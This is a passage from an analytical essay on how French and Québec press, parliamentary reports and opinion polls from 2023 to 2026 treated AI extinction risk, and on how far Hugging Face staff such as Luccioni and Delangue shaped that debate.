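Sciences Po's médialab studied criticism of AI in an earlier project, Algoglitch. Its *AI critiques in the press* covers five years of articles from the United States and Britain. The researchers trained software to separate critical articles from the rest, then mapped which terms tended to appear together. According to *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods*, the criticism fell into two distinct groups. The first concerns everyday algorithms, such as those that rank posts or search results, and deals with bias, discrimination, surveillance and censorship. The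 second concerns robots and autonomous AI, and whether people can control machines that match or exceed them. In *Robots vs algorithms* (2022), Maxime Crépel and Dominique Cardon call the first kind critique and the second prophecy.

Present harms and fears of runaway machines were both established subjects in the English-language press, but they appeared largely in different articles, about different technologies and different periods of time. The médialab also found that press coverage of AI grew over the five years, so articles about robots could multiply without displacing articles about bias. Showing that the two subjects compete, as the distraction argument claims, would require finding a period when one grew and the other shrank.

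The French press may have followed a different pattern, so these results are only a rough guide to it. The method also has a weakness that matters particularly for extinction, which is that articles dismissing the risk contain many of the same words as articles warning of it. Software that groups words can show that a newspaper discussed runaway machines, but someone has to read the articles to learn whether the journalist thought the threat was real.

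The project has studied Canada's national press. In *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues treated 2012 to 2021 as a cycle of enthusiasm for AI. In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) observed that mainstream coverage often stresses the technology's benefits and economic potential over its growing downsides. They call AI a "cold controversy" in the traditional media, meaning roughly that the news seldom presents it as a matter of debate, though there is plenty to debate. In an April 2023 article for The Conversation, the same three researchers complained that the news reflected business and government hype and left out critical voices.

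Colleret and Gingras had made a similar complaint about Québec's AI sector in 2020. If the press rarely quoted critics of any kind, a well-informed critic such as Luccioni had more to add in Montréal than in Paris, where journalists could already turn to Ganascia, Julia and Alombert. She could add criticism of AI in general, but before 2023 she had little alarm about extinction to correct, because a press that mostly printed good news about AI had not been spreading it.

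The INRS team also interviewed researchers in computing, health and the social sciences for *Sciences et dissonances*. They report that ChatGPT shook whole research communities, and that computer scientists took to social and traditional media to argue about existential dangers. They devote a section to the media wave around the "godfathers of AI", the usual name for Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. They also point out that the same experts went from calling AI revolutionary to calling it dangerous within a few years, citing texts by Bengio from 2016 and 2023. (Changing one's mind as systems improve is not a sign of bad faith.)

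The heading of another section is a question about whether fears have become a new strategy for obtaining funds. This is a Québec version of the claim that people who raise alarms benefit from doing so, and it can apply to Bengio because researchers compete for grants. The same suspicion applies to researchers who study bias or energy use. The INRS team work in Québec universities, so this argument had been raised in the province by 2024 without help from Hugging Face.

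### What French documents have taken from Hugging Face

A citation is better evidence of influence than a similar opinion, because the writer has named the person. Its significance depends on what the writer borrowed. The table lists known cases in France.

| Document | Whose words or work | What the writer took |
|---|---|---|
| PEReN's study of generative AI | Luccioni | Research on AI's environmental impact |
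| Usbek & Rica's booklet for a public debate, 2025 | Luccioni | Research on AI's environmental impact |
| CNIL's analysis of open-source AI, 2024 | The company | Its software, as an example of how developers work |
| Renaissance Numérique's publication, February 2026 | The company | The number of models on its platform |
| Begeek's article, July 2026 | Delangue | His warning about concentrated power |
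| Goodtech's article, September 2026 | Delangue | His argument about "asymmetry" |
| Barrot's essay, autumn 2026 | The company and Delangue | The July attack, as evidence of a real threat |

The think tank Renaissance Numérique's (2026) conversation with Laurent Daudet, a physicist and AI entrepreneur, is a typical case. It cites Hugging Face as a source of industry statistics, using the figure of more than 2 million models on the platform to illustrate how fast models are multiplying.

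None of these writers borrowed an estimate of extinction risk. Goodtech came closest. It added to Delangue's argument by claiming that makers of closed models exploit the threat of catastrophe. Barrot used the company's misfortune to argue that AI was more dangerous than people thought. His essay would count towards Hugging Face's reach in a tally of mentions, although its conclusion goes against Delangue's.

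Luccioni's energy research is the clearest example of how people can cite a researcher's figures without sharing her scepticism about extinction risk. An official at the ecology ministry writing a note on data centres could cite her measurement of the electricity needed to generate 1,000 images. The official would have to trust the measurement, but the note would not depend on whether superintelligence is possible, and the official might privately expect AI to kill everyone. Someone campaigning for a pause could use the same figure as another reason for one.

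In June 2024 the French standards body AFNOR published its reference on frugal AI, a technical guide to assessing and reducing the environmental impact of AI systems. A citation of Luccioni in such a guide would be good evidence of influence on French energy policy, where she had most to contribute. It would not be evidence either way about her influence on the extinction debate, which is outside the guide's subject.

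### Hearings and parliamentary reports

Lists of witnesses are weaker evidence of influence than citations. Politicians often invite people they disagree with, or invite a company because it is well known, so a name in an annex shows access to politicians but is little evidence of influence. For example, the official record of Pistilli's 2024 hearing at Paris City Hall names her as Hugging Face's ethicist, and Ville de Paris (2025) lists two members of the Conseil parisien des Européens, an advisory body of European residents, among those present. Showing that she influenced them would require a later municipal text that uses her argument.

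*ChatGPT, et après ?* (OPECST, 2024), the official summary of parliament's report on generative AI, opens with a parody of the *Communist Manifesto* in which artificial intelligence is the spectre haunting the world. It says this spectre feeds "angoisses irrationnelles" (irrational anxieties) as much as excessive expectations. The rapporteurs are milder elsewhere in the summary, where they remark that fears are not always justified.

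The full report, on the Sénat's website, has an epigraph from Georges Bernanos, a French Catholic novelist who attacked the civilisation of machines in the 1940s. In it, he complains that progress now lies in techniques for using human beings more efficiently. The rapporteurs thus combined a dismissal of irrational fear with an old French worry about what machines do to people. Parliament's science office had already put the word "démystifiée" in the title of its 2017 AI report, so it thought the public was too frightened before it heard from a Hugging Face witness in 2024.

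Later official texts could still show a change if they credited someone from Hugging Face with the science-fiction objection. There seems to be no published count of such credits for France or Québec, and the seven cases in the table are only examples.

### Most of the French public does not share the scepticism

In September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed people in six Western countries about AI and extinction for the news outlet Politico. Loupia (2026) reported in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* that more than six in ten French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to agree.

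Levy (2026), in *IA avancée*, reports the French results of a Public First survey that questioned 2,094 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 12.2 per cent considered the destruction of humanity almost certain, 23.5 per cent saw a significant risk and 26.6 per cent a moderate one. Only 6.3 per cent ruled out any danger. The remaining 31.4 per cent presumably saw a small risk or didn't know.

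At most 38 per cent could therefore have agreed with Delangue, who said that November that the threat was near zero, and the true share is probably much lower. Ganascia and Julia hold a minority view among their compatriots.

The survey's fieldwork began five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. The heads of leading AI companies were also asking for a slowdown that week, so respondents may have been more worried than usual. "Moderate", like Delangue's "near zero", can also cover very different probabilities. The survey shows that most French people don't dismiss the danger, but not how likely they think it is.

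Public First also tested the claim about motives, the only one of the six themes that any of these surveys measured directly. Asked about warnings from inside the laboratories, 49.2 per cent of French respondents thought they were sincere, while a substantial minority, 25.4 per cent, considered them a marketing ploy. That suspicion was more common among people aged 25 to 34, at 34.2 per cent. Ganascia had published the claim in 2017. The NVO article that made the same accusation appeared two weeks after the fieldwork, so it can't have influenced the answers.

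Levy quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American organisation that favours new technology, who sees a familiar pattern of panic in which people fear a technology before they have experience of it. The finding that 22 per cent of French respondents never use AI gives this some support. But if inexperience were the main cause, the people who use AI most should be the least worried. Only 4.8 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 never use AI, yet 55.3 per cent of them wanted to pause the most advanced models, the highest share of any age group. Overall, 48.3 per cent of respondents wanted a pause and 33.4 per cent wanted development to continue.

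OpinionWay carried out a second survey in spring 2026 for CeSIA, the Paris non-profit that campaigns for red lines. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that three quarters of respondents feared losing control of some AI systems, and 78 per cent worried that AI could help people design chemical or biological weapons. Only 8 per cent wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42 per cent wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it.

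CeSIA has an interest in these answers, and people readily agree that they are worried when a pollster names a frightening possibility. But the survey shows that the desire to restrain AI was already widespread in May, before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation in the autumn, so those events didn't create it. They may have strengthened it, since OpinionWay's 42 per cent includes people who only wanted a slowdown, while the 48.3 per cent in Public First's poll wanted the most advanced models suspended.

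CeSIA also reports that respondents worried about present harms such as scams, fake videos and biased algorithms. Concern about the future had evidently not replaced these worries, which agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments in the United States and Britain.

### Two meanings of scepticism

Like many of their intellectuals, the French have a low opinion of AI. In autumn 2025 YouGov surveyed seven European Union countries and called the French the most sceptical, because 44 per cent expected AI to have a negative impact on society and only 31 per cent a positive one. France was also the only country surveyed where more people expected AI to harm the European economy than to benefit it. Sceptics in this sense doubt that AI will do much good, and they may find extinction easier to believe than enthusiasts do.

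Alombert and Sadin are sceptics whose readers could reasonably come away more frightened of AI. Julia is a different kind of sceptic, who doubts that machines are capable enough to be dangerous. Surveys suggest that the public has adopted the general unease about AI but not Julia's reassurance.

The gap between experts and the public also shows up as a difference in education. Cluster17's *Le regard des Français sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a February 2025 survey of 1,543 people, found that 37 per cent of those who had left school without the baccalauréat saw AI as a threat, compared with 15 per cent of those with at least five years of higher education. The question wasn't about extinction, but the difference is relevant to whom Pistilli reached. Her best-documented French audiences were at universities, at City Hall and among the readers of a long-form magazine, and were probably less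 worried than average before she spoke. Television may have brought her a broader audience.

In the same survey, 76 per cent of respondents saw AI as an opportunity for medicine, but 60 per cent saw it as a threat to information and 49 per cent as a threat to culture. People who see AI as a threat to information or culture already recognise that it can harm society without destroying it.

### What changed from 2023 to 2026

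The best comparison over time suggests that French opinion of AI changed little before the autumn of 2026. In early 2023 the pollster Odoxa found that 53 per cent of the French saw AI as a threat and 46 per cent as an opportunity. In June 2026 another pollster, Elabe, surveyed 1,503 people, and Xinhua reported that 54 per cent saw AI first as a threat and 45 per cent as an opportunity. Boursorama's *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois* (2026) emphasised that two thirds of the French now used AI.

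Other apparent trends are less reliable. Cluster17's *Sondage Le Point IA* (2023) found that 8 per cent considered AI to be progress for humanity, and in its 2025 survey 49 per cent called AI progress. A change in the questions or answer options is a much more likely explanation than a real sixfold increase in two years. Opinion on regulation, for which Cluster17 published its own comparison with 2023, changed far less. In 2025, 74 per cent wanted to regulate AI's development, 14 per cent to leave it free and 5 per cent to prevent it, and none of these shares had changed by more than eight points.

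| Date | Pollster | French result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Odoxa | 53% see a threat, 46% an opportunity |
| February 2025 | Cluster17 | 25% see a threat, 49% progress, 26% neither |
| Autumn 2025 | YouGov | 44% expect a negative effect on society, 31% a positive one |
| Spring 2026 | OpinionWay | 75% fear loss of control of some systems |
| June 2026 | Elabe | 54% see a threat, 45% an opportunity |
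| September 2026 | Public First | 62.3% see at least a moderate risk of humanity's destruction |

Most of the differences in the table probably come from the questions. Odoxa and Elabe seem to have made people choose between threat and opportunity, and almost everyone did. Cluster17 let them answer "neither", and a quarter did. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey, from before the autumn alarm, in which 41 to 45 per cent of people in France and four other countries were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. A large part of the public has no settled opinion and will give either side a majority if a pollster makes them choose.

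In October 2026, *L'IA a gagné les marchés*, an article in *Le Grand Continent*, presented a seven-country survey as evidence that opinion had turned against AI. If opinion turned in France, it most likely did so after June. There is no comparable French figure on extinction risk from 2023, so nobody can say whether belief in the risk rose or fell while Pistilli and Luccioni worked at Hugging Face.

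### Québec

Public First's six-country survey found that about 53 per cent of Canadians were willing to let their country fall behind in exchange for safer AI, compared with 42.6 per cent of the French. The national result is a poor guide to opinion in Québec. The province has a little over a fifth of Canada's population, so a sample of 2,000 would include roughly 440 Quebecers, and a result for them alone would have a margin of error of nearly five points. French-speaking Quebecers, who watch Bengio on *Tout le monde en parle*, may also differ from other Canadians.

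The polling firm Léger surveyed 1,544 Canadians from 10 to 12 March 2023, less than two weeks before the open letter that called for a pause. The Association d'études canadiennes' *Intelligence artificielle* (2023) presents the survey as the first in a series and emphasizes the differences between generations. A later survey with the same questions could show how opinion changed after Bengio became known for his warnings.

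In late November 2026, Pieuvre's *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* (2026), written by the Québec news agency Agence Science-Presse, described AI's risks as very real but said that nobody can calculate a probability of extinction. This position fully supports neither Bengio's critics nor his supporters. It equally undermines the estimate of more than 10 per cent that a campaigner had attributed to Anthropic in September and Delangue's "near zero", since nobody can know that the probability is tiny without being able to calculate it.

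### Gaps that hide influence

French newspapers keep much of their archive behind paywalls, and broadcasters seldom publish transcripts. A viewer who stopped worrying about extinction after hearing Pistilli on TF1 would leave no written record. The available evidence therefore probably understates Hugging Face's reach more than Ganascia's, because his main argument is in a dated book, while the company's staff mostly spoke. It may also omit sceptical broadcasts by local scientists from before 2017, which would make the company's contribution look even less original.

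Researchers could close part of the gap by searching newspapers and broadcast transcripts. France's national audiovisual institute, INA, keeps an archive of radio and television, and software can now transcribe speech cheaply. Researchers could search for the names of Pistilli, Luccioni, Wolf and Delangue and note whether each appearance concerned energy, openness, chatbots or extinction. They could then do the same for Ganascia, Julia and LeCun, to see whom later speakers credited.

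None of the survey results above refers to these speakers by name. A pollster could ask people whether they had heard of Luccioni, but those who had would also differ from the rest in education and interests, so comparing the two groups' opinions would not isolate her influence. A better test would be to randomly assign people to watch a French interview with Luccioni, one with Ganascia or a programme about gardening, then ask them all about extinction risk. If Luccioni's viewers were less worried than the gardening group, her interview would have had an effect. If Ganascia's viewers differed from the gardening group by the same amount, a French broadcaster could have had the same effect by inviting him instead.
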